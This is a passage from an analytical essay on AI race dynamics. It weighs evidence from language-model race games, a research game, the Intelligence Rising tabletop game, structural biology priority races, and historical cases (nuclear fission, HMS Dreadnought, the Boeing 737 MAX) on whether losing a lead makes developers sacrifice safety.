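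It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. They also gave Qwen versions of the game in which letters replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". Changing the story around the game altered Qwen's decisions with one assignment of letters, but not when the letters were swapped. A larger model would probably do better on such tests, but a low rate of Unsafe play could still reflect avoidance of the word "Unsafe" more than a judgment about the risk.

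If developers relied on AI systems for advice about when to release a product, the lack of variety in that advice could matter more than its average level of caution. A race between people mixes cautious and reckless players, but if every company consulted the same model, they might all slow down or all rush. A company that wanted to win could probably also get bold advice from a model that is cautious by default, because one sentence of instruction can move a model from one extreme to the other. These are guesses, since no model in the experiment advised a person or played against a different model.

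### Hurrying instead of working harder

In the AI race game, players can speed up only by choosing Unsafe. The argument for secrecy depends on companies also cutting corners when they could put in more effort instead. Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave people both options in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. A journal approved their hypotheses and methods before they ran the main experiment, so their central results are confirmatory, unlike the race results.

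In one experiment, 260 students saw a series of grids, each with 25 covered tiles. The students uncovered tiles one at a time and guessed whether yellow or blue was more common, gaining a point for a correct guess and losing a point for a wrong one. Uncovering more tiles made a guess more reliable but took longer. In the competitive version, a student scored nothing on a grid if a rival had already guessed it correctly.

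Students who faced a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were about 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. Half of all students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could beat a rival by calculating faster without losing accuracy. Competition did not make them noticeably faster, but they uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles and their accuracy fell by about the same amount.

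This is good evidence for the premise that people under competition work faster by taking less care, even when they could work harder instead. But earlier experiments found that competition increases effort, often in tasks where effort was the only way to win. Tiokhin and Derex cautiously suggest that people may prefer to guess early because it is easier than calculating faster. Company managers, unlike these students, don't have to do the extra work themselves.

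The experiment compares having a rival with having none, so it does not test whether a closer rival makes people hurry more. The rivals were also recordings of earlier students who had played without competition, so they could not react. Two live players might have pushed each other to guess earlier and earlier, although the payoffs discourage guessing too early. Tiokhin and Derex calculate that the best response to someone who guesses after very few tiles is to take more time, because the hasty rival will often be wrong and leave the point available. Waiting for a rival's mistake works only when the mistake is harmless to everyone else, and would be a poor strategy if it could cause a catastrophe.

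The stakes were also small, since a wrong guess cost a student only 15 cents.

### Public breakthroughs in a tabletop game

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about an AI race that includes publicity, theft and a shared disaster. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, openly or in secret. The most advanced technology in the game is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

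No team delayed deploying such a system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the risks of AI, and the teams playing companies often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. In the final stages, they typically put most of their research effort into capability and then rushed to add the missing safety technologies.

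Players were more willing to slow down earlier in the game. In some games they paused before reaching the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe. A pause may be easier to accept when victory is still several turns away. But when teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, at least one usually broke the agreement.

The games come closer than any of the experiments to the situation in which a breakthrough becomes public. When all research was open, the companies almost always began to race. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI in the same final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of companies doing so after a basic research breakthrough is released. Sometimes one of the teams had already made that breakthrough, and sometimes the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery.

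Secrecy gave teams little protection. The theft of trained models or secret methods was one of the most common events across the games, and teams that had guarded their lead for hours could lose it in the last turn. Losing a lead could set off a rush to deploy. A lead could also start a conflict if others knew about it. In quite a few games, the side in second place discovered that its rival was close to radically transformative AI and used cyber operations or military force to stop it.

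In Intelligence Rising, each team that deploys an advanced system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Unlike in the two-player experiment, a single failure spoils the outcome for every team. Teams knew this and still did not wait, but the players had nothing real to lose, and if a team held back in the last turn, a rival could still deploy.

These observations are better for suggesting what might happen than for estimating how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly report patterns as "common" or "frequent" without counting them. They also wrote rules under which companies race ahead unless governments act, and deliberately made technical progress fast, so a race in the game is weak evidence that one would develop without those rules.

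### What a test of a lost lead would need

None of these studies takes a lead away from randomly chosen players and measures what they do next. In the two-player race, a lead changes by at most half a step per round, always through the players' own choices. Both players see every change, so the experiment cannot show whether publicity makes a difference. Intelligence Rising includes sudden leaks and public discoveries, but nobody replayed the same game with the discovery kept secret.

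A direct test could use the same two-player race. After the fourth round, the computer would move some randomly chosen trailing players level with their rivals, and tell only some of those rivals. Comparing leaders who kept their lead with leaders who knew they had lost it would measure the whole effect of a public breakthrough. Among leaders who lost their lead, comparing those who knew with those who didn't would separate the effect of the news from the effect of the rival's progress. This would be fairly easy with language models, since Pham and colleagues already restore saved positions from earlier races and ask a model to choose again. They did this to vary the story around the game, but the same method could vary the size of a lead.

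The test would also need a risk that all players share, because a developer could not avoid a shared catastrophe by coming second. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, a setback hurts only the winner. They calculate that when the maximum risk is 90%, following an Unsafe rival from half a step behind can even be profitable, because the follower collects the payments from each round while the rival bears all the risk.

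Making the setback wipe out both players' earnings would not fix this alone. In a nine-round race, the loser keeps only about 5 to 17 units, while a winner who avoids a setback gets at least 109. Losing is therefore almost as bad as a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.9 in the one-shot models. To put players in the position of developers who fear that AI could kill everyone, an experimenter could pay the loser 90 units whenever the race ends without a setback, which would lower enmity to roughly 0.1. The one-shot models predict that most leaders would then stay careful even after a rival had nearly caught up, but none of these experiments tests that prediction.

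## Evidence from scientists racing to publish

The players in these experiments raced for small sums or for nothing. A scientist can work on a project for years and lose much of the credit because another team publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this threat affects research quality. They used records from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

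### A field with time stamps and quality scores

Structural biologists can tell more easily than most scientists whether two teams did the same project and which did it better, because a project usually has one right answer, the shape of a particular protein. A team normally grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a computer model of the protein until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. Better crystals and longer work on the model both give a more accurate shape.

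Journals require teams to upload each protein's shape to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the entry confidential until the paper is published, or for a year at most. Each entry includes the protein's chemical sequence, so researchers can tell whether two teams solved the same protein. It usually also includes the dates when the team collected its X-ray data and uploaded the finished model. The time between these dates is only part of the project, because the team has to grow the crystals first, which can take the longest.

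The archive also calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists cannot exaggerate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into one score: how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it, and how much of the protein bends at implausible angles. A high score means the team did the work well, whether or not the protein is important.

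They measured importance separately, by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper on each protein. The prediction used only facts available before the project began, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's *potential*. It is a rough guide, explaining about 18% of the variation in how papers ranked by citations.

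### When to stop working

Every team has to decide when its model is good enough to publish. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) analyzes this choice for a researcher who makes a breakthrough in private and decides how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but a rival may publish first. When two researchers differ in efficiency, the more efficient one always waits longer. Similarly, in the 2013 model of an AI race, stronger teams take more precautions when each team knows only its own capability.

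Hill and Stein's model adds a decision about which projects to start. Two scientists can each invest in trying to start the same project, and the more one invests, the more likely that scientist is to start it. Neither can see whether the other has started, but both invest more in promising projects, so a rival is more likely there. As a result, scientists in the model spend the least time on the most promising projects.

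A scientist with no rival stops when the project's quality is improving only at the rate r at which she discounts future credit. If there may be a rival, Hill and Stein show that she stops earlier, when the rate of improvement is still

r + g(a − b) / (Δ × (2a − g(a − b))).

Here g is the chance that a rival has started, a and b are the credit for finishing first and second, and Δ is the largest possible gap between the two start dates. Scientists publish sooner when a rival is more likely, when finishing second earns less credit, or when rivals tend to start at about the same time. Neither scientist can see the other's progress, so neither can scare the other off by pulling ahead, the way companies do in some models of patent races.

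### Important projects were hastier and less accurate

Hill and Stein tested these predictions on the first published shapes of 16,215 proteins, all from ordinary university and company laboratories. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. They counted a project as part of a race if a second team had uploaded its own result for the same protein before the first team's result became public.

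High-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than low-potential ones, an increase of about 60%. Teams finished them more than two months faster than low-potential projects, which typically took about 22 months. Their quality was also about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average project to roughly the bottom quarter.

When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, which suggests that the quality gap doesn't arise just because careless scientists prefer glamorous projects. The difference in speed shrank to about six weeks in that comparison and was no longer statistically significant. Important proteins may also be harder to solve, but this seems to explain little of the quality gap, since adjusting for protein size, which strongly affects difficulty,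 reduced it by only about 10%.

Publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of proteins provide a better check on difficulty. They published papers on only about 20% of their results, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to care about being first. If difficulty alone explained the drop in quality for important proteins, the drop should be the same in both groups. Quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and 0.26 in the public groups, a difference of about 0.4. The public groups also spent more time on high-potential proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less.

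Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, because the public groups probably cared somewhat about priority. But it could be too high, since those groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins, and difficulty may have affected the two kinds of laboratory differently.

A more direct comparison gives weaker support. Projects that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than other projects, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein argue that this comparison understates the effect, because scientists usually don't know whether they have a rival, so they react to the threat of one. So they also compared projects on human proteins with projects on those of other species. Human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses, and projects on them were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Teams finished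 these projects about two months sooner, with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is evidence about competition only if human proteins do not differ in some other way that affects quality.

The survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that the chance of a rival was below 10%, and others that it was above 90%. The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for the second. Expecting a rival also lowered an index of planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, by 3.4%. Plans to repeat the main experiment and run additional ones fell by between 5% and 10%.

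So scientists expected to save a third of the time while dropping few of the checks. They may have planned to work harder on the project, or to save time on steps that the survey did not list. This suggests that people can hurry without cutting safety work in proportion to the time they save. But people may not want to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. A wider survey of more than 8,000 scientists in ten fields, including structural biology, gave broadly similar results.

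### Repairing hasty work

A low-quality model can show what a protein does, but drug designers need more detail. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' models fell below one proposed quality threshold for drug design.

Hill and Stein estimate that other scientists, by producing new structures of the same proteins, later closed about 75% of the quality gap that the two attribute to racing. The first improvement came after 3.1 years on average. Scientists usually had to start again with new crystals, which took much more work than a little extra care by the first team would have.

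Hill and Stein put the total cost of these repeats since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The low figure is based on about 19,000 repeats at $80,000 each, and the high figure on about 55,000 at $160,000 each. The high figure includes repeats that did not improve on the original, so it probably overstates the laboratory costs caused by haste. Neither figure includes the cost of delays to drug research.

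### Losing costs less than scientists expect

How much a scientist gains by hurrying depends on what the loser of the race gets. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examined 1,611 races in which both teams had finished their work before either result became public. The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations over five years and was about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The winner got about 56% of the two papers' combined citations and the loser 44%, whereas many models of innovation races assume that the loser gets nothing.

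Scientists expected losing a race to be much worse than it was. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent thought a losing paper would receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's. Respondents also estimated a 27% chance of losing a race after submitting a paper but before publishing it. The actual figure was 3% for all projects and 8% for those most like the one in the survey question. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

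The fear has some basis, though. Members of losing teams also received 20% fewer citations for the work they published over the next five years, and early-career scientists received 34% fewer. Respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlap with theirs but don't solve the same protein structure. Hill and Stein's data would not include those papers.

The formula from their model shows how much an exaggerated fear could matter. Suppose a project reaches 63% of its possible quality after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three. The scientist discounts future credit by 5% a year and thinks there is an even chance of a rival, who would have started at most a year before or after her. If both scientists hold the same belief about what losing costs, they stop at these points:

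| Belief | Time spent | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 37 months | 95% |
| The loser gets 21% less credit, as measured | 28 months | 90% |
| The loser gets 59% less credit, as scientists expect | 20 months | 82% |
| The loser gets nothing | 15 months | 72% |

With these invented numbers, the mistaken belief shortens the project by eight months. Correcting the belief would restore those months without protecting anyone's lead. Hill and Stein did not test whether scientists slow down when they learn the true figures.

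### When the result comes out early

Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not finished their models when a rival's result became public. Their projects took 1.4 years longer than those of teams that had already uploaded their work when they lost. They covered more proteins in each paper and wrote more about what the proteins do. They were also more likely to use a method that builds a new model from an existing one, which suggests they learned from the winner's published result.

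In these cases, a public breakthrough helped rivals but also seems to have slowed them down, because they could no longer be first. Part of the 1.4 years comes from the archive's rule that teams must release a result within a year of uploading it. The comparison also leaves out teams that gave up before uploading anything. An AI company that loses the race to one capability would have less reason to slow down, since it can immediately start racing for the next.

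In the early days of structural biology, publicity could even protect a lead. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other scientists usually left that protein alone, which gave the team time to build its model carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and became more competitive, and scientists turned to secrecy. AI companies could in principle agree on a similar custom, but they would have to give up a valuable product instead of one protein among thousands.

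### How far the comparison with AI goes

This is good evidence that people hurry and do worse work when they fear that a rival will beat them, even when their careers depend on the result. It only partly supports the argument for secrecy, because none of these scientists was protecting a lead they could see. Hill and Stein predict from their model that rivals who start closer together publish sooner, but did not test this. AI developers can see the models their rivals release, though not everything their rivals are working on. A developer that knows it is ahead could be more careful than these scientists were, and losing that lead could make it hurry more.

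AI executives may also rush if they think the second company to build a powerful system will get almost nothing, even when the actual first-mover advantage is small. Structural biologists overestimated how much they would lose by coming second, despite years of experience with such races. AI executives have less experience, but nobody knows whether they make the same mistake. They might be right to fear coming second in a market where one company could take most of the profits.

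Scientists in this field also cut corners on work that anyone can check, since the archive displays quality scores for every published protein structure. Customers and rivals usually find it harder to see how thoroughly a company has tested an AI system for dangerous behaviour. Companies could therefore be more tempted to save time on those tests than scientists are to publish a low-quality structure.

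But an inaccurate protein model does little harm to the scientist who publishes it, so these scientists had much less reason to be careful than developers who fear an AI catastrophe. If such developers hurry anyway, the damage could also be much harder to undo. Other scientists had three years on average to improve a poor protein model by repeating the experiment. A company can fix many ordinary software faults after release, but it cannot recall an open-weights model that people have already downloaded.

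## Historical cases

A biologist who is beaten to publication loses some citations. Companies and governments have raced for markets and weapons, where coming second could do far more harm. Even so, economists who study companies have found it hard to show that being first is usually an advantage.

### What first movers gain and how long they stay ahead

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes several ways a first mover can benefit. It can patent what it learns, take scarce resources such as the best sites, and win customers who later find it expensive to switch. But it also has disadvantages. Later entrants can use what the pioneer paid to develop, and they can wait until they know that the technology works and that people will buy it. A new technology may give them another way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. The free use of a pioneer's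 work is a form of diffusion, and a proof of possibility ends the uncertainty.

Early research probably exaggerated the advantages of entering a market first. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, the early samples of "pioneers" contained many companies that had entered after the real first mover failed. Suppose ten companies each open a new market, and six go bankrupt and leave their markets to followers. A researcher who treats the oldest surviving company in each market as its pioneer will count ten successes instead of four.

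For strategic technologies, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
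| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends with a Soviet test in November 1955. Counting the Soviet device of 1953, which got only a small part of its energy from fusion, would shorten the gap to nine months. The first American in space did not go into orbit, so counting only orbital flights would lengthen the gap for human spaceflight to ten months.

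A short gap usually means that both sides were already working on the technology. In 1956, a year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US Army was already flying an earlier version of the rocket that would launch the first American satellite. The four-month gap between the two satellites therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to copy one. The table also leaves out races that one side abandoned. For example, the Soviet Union never landed a person on the Moon, so that American lead has no end date.

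Bostrom notes that laggards often benefited from spying and published information, and that knowing a breakthrough was possible could spur them on. But others can also discover a secret breakthrough independently. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers found the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. They kept the ideas secret, but academic researchers found them too and published them in 1976 and 1978.

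Famous races are a selective sample, just as surviving pioneers are. People remember the atomic bomb, HMS *Dreadnought* and the Boeing 737 MAX because of a destroyed city, an arms race and two plane crashes. Few historians write about a company that heard of a rival's breakthrough and finished its tests without rushing. The three cases can show how a lost lead might affect safety, but not how often it does.

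### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in New York, had worried about this since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing before anyone showed that a chain reaction could work.

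In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) reconstructed the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. Only two groups were then measuring the neutrons that fission releases: Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, and Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University. The French published their first result in March 1939, within days of the Columbia group finishing its own papers.

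Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", but he agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked its journal to delay printing. On 31 March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf proposed a wider scheme to the French. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect the physicists' claim to be first but would not print the papers. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange copies. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

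Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy in principle and his team did not believe that everyone would stay silent. If another group published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American news report that wrongly described their result as confirming work already announced in Washington, so they thought the secret was out. Joliot wrote in his final cable, "my opinion is to publish now". Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them, instead of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

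On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the war office. Weart credits the French results with setting off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

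This is good evidence that a proof of possibility can start a race, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented one. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. German physicists could also have counted the neutrons themselves, so Szilard's plan might have gained only months. The French paper helped the eventual winner as well as Germany. Thomson went on to chair the British committee that concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the committee's report helped persuade the American government to build one.

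#### The silence of the journals

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld a paper of his own in February 1940 and persuaded several colleagues to do the same, but an official committee on uranium left censorship to the scientists. Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing that their work could lead to fuel for a bomb.

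The protests that followed allowed Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a voluntary system. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and a committee of scientists decided which were harmless. Within weeks, Breit had stopped sensitive results from being published, without government involvement. As in Szilard's plan, authors kept their original dates and could expect to publish later. The fall of France had persuaded physicists who would have opposed censorship six months earlier to accept it.

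One of the withheld results was a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon could be used in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy may have mattered less than that, because German officials also had evidence that purer carbon would work but thought it too expensive, and in 1942 they decided against a full-scale bomb programme. Still, the measurement stayed secret long after the general possibility of a bomb had become public.

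The absence of papers was also evidence of secret work. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover a new form of fission in 1940, was an air force lieutenant in early 1942. In a university library in Voronezh, he looked for foreign responses to his discovery and found that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The government approved a small one in September.

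Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already obtained the British committee's conclusions in autumn 1941. His inference also required a specialist's knowledge of which names should have been in the journals. But a rival employs such specialists, so a developer that suddenly stops publishing on a subject may reveal that it has become important.

The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 removed any remaining doubt that an atomic bomb could work. Within days the American government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a powerful committee to build one. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949. It used a design close to the American one, which spies had supplied, so the 49-month gap between the first American and Soviet tests reflects theft as well as the effect of the news.

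#### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The Americans built the atomic bomb fearing a German lead. Germany had no large bomb programme from 1942 onwards, but the Americans did not know this until late in the war. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb project for lessons about dangerous technologies, treats this as a potential existential risk that the scientists had to manage. Their calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely.

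According to Emery and colleagues, Teller privately asked for a delay so that the project could do more calculations and tests. They attribute the decision to go ahead partly to uncertainty about German progress. This fits the argument that a developer with a close rival gives up time for safety work, although Germany was not actually a close rival. Accurate information about Germany would have reduced the pressure to go ahead.

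The later history fits less well. Emery and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after the German surrender, when the hurry came from the war with Japan and President Truman's approaching conference with Stalin. After that, a four-year lead did not by itself make Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, careful. Two physicists there received fatal doses of radiation while assembling material around a bomb core by hand, one in August 1945 and the other in May 1946. Both accidents happened after Japan had agreed to surrender and while the United States was the only country with a bomb.

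### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

At the start of the twentieth century, Britain had by far the largest fleet of battleships in the world. A typical battleship carried four heavy guns and many lighter ones. HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns and had steam turbines that made it about three knots faster. It made older battleships second-rate, so Britain's large lead in them counted for less.

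If Britain had 40 of the older ships and Germany 20, to use invented numbers, Germany would have had to build 20 more to catch up. But if only the new type counted, Britain's lead after *Dreadnought* was a single ship. Critics in the navy accused Admiral John Fisher, its head and the main force behind the project, of throwing away an advantage that Britain had spent decades building.

Fisher answered that other countries were about to build such ships anyway. He had a strong case. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had proposed a similar battleship in a well-known naval yearbook in 1903. In March 1905, before work on *Dreadnought* began, the US Congress approved two ships armed mainly with heavy guns. Japan started building one that May, although a shortage of heavy guns forced its navy to fit a mix of gun sizes. If Britain had held back, it would probably have kept its old lead for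 only a few years, and another navy might then have built the first such ship.

The British kept the details of *Dreadnought*'s design secret and built the ship in about 14 months, when a battleship usually took around three years. Germany had to redesign its next battleships and began no new ones for almost two years. The first German ship of the new type entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. By then Britain had at least four such battleships and three battlecruisers, which were faster and had heavy guns but thinner armour. Britain had given up its lead in older ships but used its shipyards to build a lead in the new type.

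But the new lead was easier to challenge. Germany passed a law in 1908 to replace its older ships sooner, which meant starting four large warships a year. In 1909, reports that Germany was secretly building even faster caused a panic in Britain, and the government agreed to order eight ships instead of the four it had planned. The reports were wrong, and by 1912 Germany had far fewer of the new ships than the British navy had feared. When war came in 1914, Britain had roughly three of the new ships for every two Germany had.

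The case gives little support to the premise that developers sacrifice safety for speed. *Dreadnought*'s builders saved time by ordering materials in advance and taking gun turrets meant for two other ships, which cost more money and caused delays elsewhere. The ship still went through sea trials. It had faults, such as a lookout post that filled with smoke from the funnel in front of it, but it served for more than a decade without a disaster caused by its rapid construction.

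The greater danger, as in any arms build-up, was war between the countries that owned the ships. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the First World War. The race damaged relations between Britain and Germany, but by 1912 Germany had begun to prioritize its army, and the crisis that started the war was in the Balkans.

Sailors gave up safety for speed once the fighting began. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 3,000 men. Thin armour was partly to blame, but crews had also stacked explosive charges outside the magazines and left protective doors open so the guns could fire faster. The British fleet was much larger than the German one, and its crews took these risks because they were under pressure to shoot quickly, not because Britain had lost its lead.

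### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2010 to 2019

The 737 MAX is the closest of the three cases to the argument about AI companies, because two companies were competing to sell a product that could kill people. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul plane with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The important news was how much airlines wanted the Airbus plane, rather than any secret method, since Boeing could buy similar engines and had already considered fitting them to its own 737.

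In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that the company would probably wait and design a completely new plane for the end of the decade. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing planes for more than ten years, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July American announced an order for 260 Airbus planes, half of them A320neos, and said it would also buy 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX in August, eight months after Airbus launched the A320neo.

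The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of records and interviewing managers and regulators. The report is critical, and the politicians behind it wanted to change the law, but it quotes many internal documents from the time.

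The new engines were larger and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. In October 2018 a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

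#### What the pressure changed

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists production pressure as the first of five themes in its findings on the Boeing 737 MAX, and traces it to competition with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from retesting the 737 MAX's electronics after changes, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of work on a simulator. In 2013 managers turned down an engineer's request for a system that would have checked the plane's airspeed readings, because of its cost and because it might have required more pilot training.

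Pilot training affected many of these decisions. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which made the plane cheaper for airlines to adopt. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials approved the removal without knowing about the redesign.

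There is strong evidence that a rival's product changed Boeing's plans, and that schedule and cost then affected decisions about safety. But the mechanism differs from the one in most race models. Boeing had nearly six years between launching the 737 MAX and putting it into service, and it already had evidence of a problem in 2012. That year, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots. More months of testing would have helped little unless managers were willing to act on the results.

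Airbus's launch probably affected Boeing most at the start, when Boeing gave up a new design and modified an old one instead. One industry analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. A modified plane was also quicker to build. But this choice did not make the crashes inevitable. Airbus had also fitted new engines to an old design, and Boeing could have connected MCAS to both sensors from the beginning, as it did after the crashes.

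#### Cost and oversight

Boeing would have cared about cost even without competition from Airbus. It was losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, its new long-distance plane, and total losses on that programme were approaching $30 billion by 2015. Former employees told investigators that the company had put finance ahead of engineering since its merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. But Boeing also spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have paid for the extra tests and the airspeed system without charging more for its planes.

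Success also created pressure, which came from having too many customers rather than from falling behind. At its peak the MAX had more than 5,000 orders, and by 2018 the factory was struggling to keep up. A supervisor, Ed Pierson, warned the general manager that tired workers and a rushed schedule were endangering quality, and said the military would stop production in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military did not have to make a profit. A slower factory would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the fault in MCAS came from the design.

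Poor oversight may explain as much as competition does. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on its behalf. In 2015 one of these employees asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A draft FAA review in February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

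Rules can protect safety during a race if companies can't get around them, as seems to be the case with drug trials. Boeing, by contrast, could describe MCAS as a small change and so influence what the regulator examined. A stricter regulator might have stopped Boeing even under the same pressure from Airbus.

The airlines and their suppliers also made mistakes. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air plane the day before the crash. On the plane's next flight, to Jakarta, the software pushed the nose down in the same way, and the pilots recovered by switching off the electric controls that MCAS was using. Their captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew took off without knowing.

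Boeing brought the 787 into service years before Airbus had a direct competitor, the A350. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, much as congressional investigators later did for the 737 MAX. Boeing made similar mistakes on both planes, although it was ahead of Airbus with the 787 and behind with the 737 MAX.

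## How fast rivals catch up after an AI breakthrough

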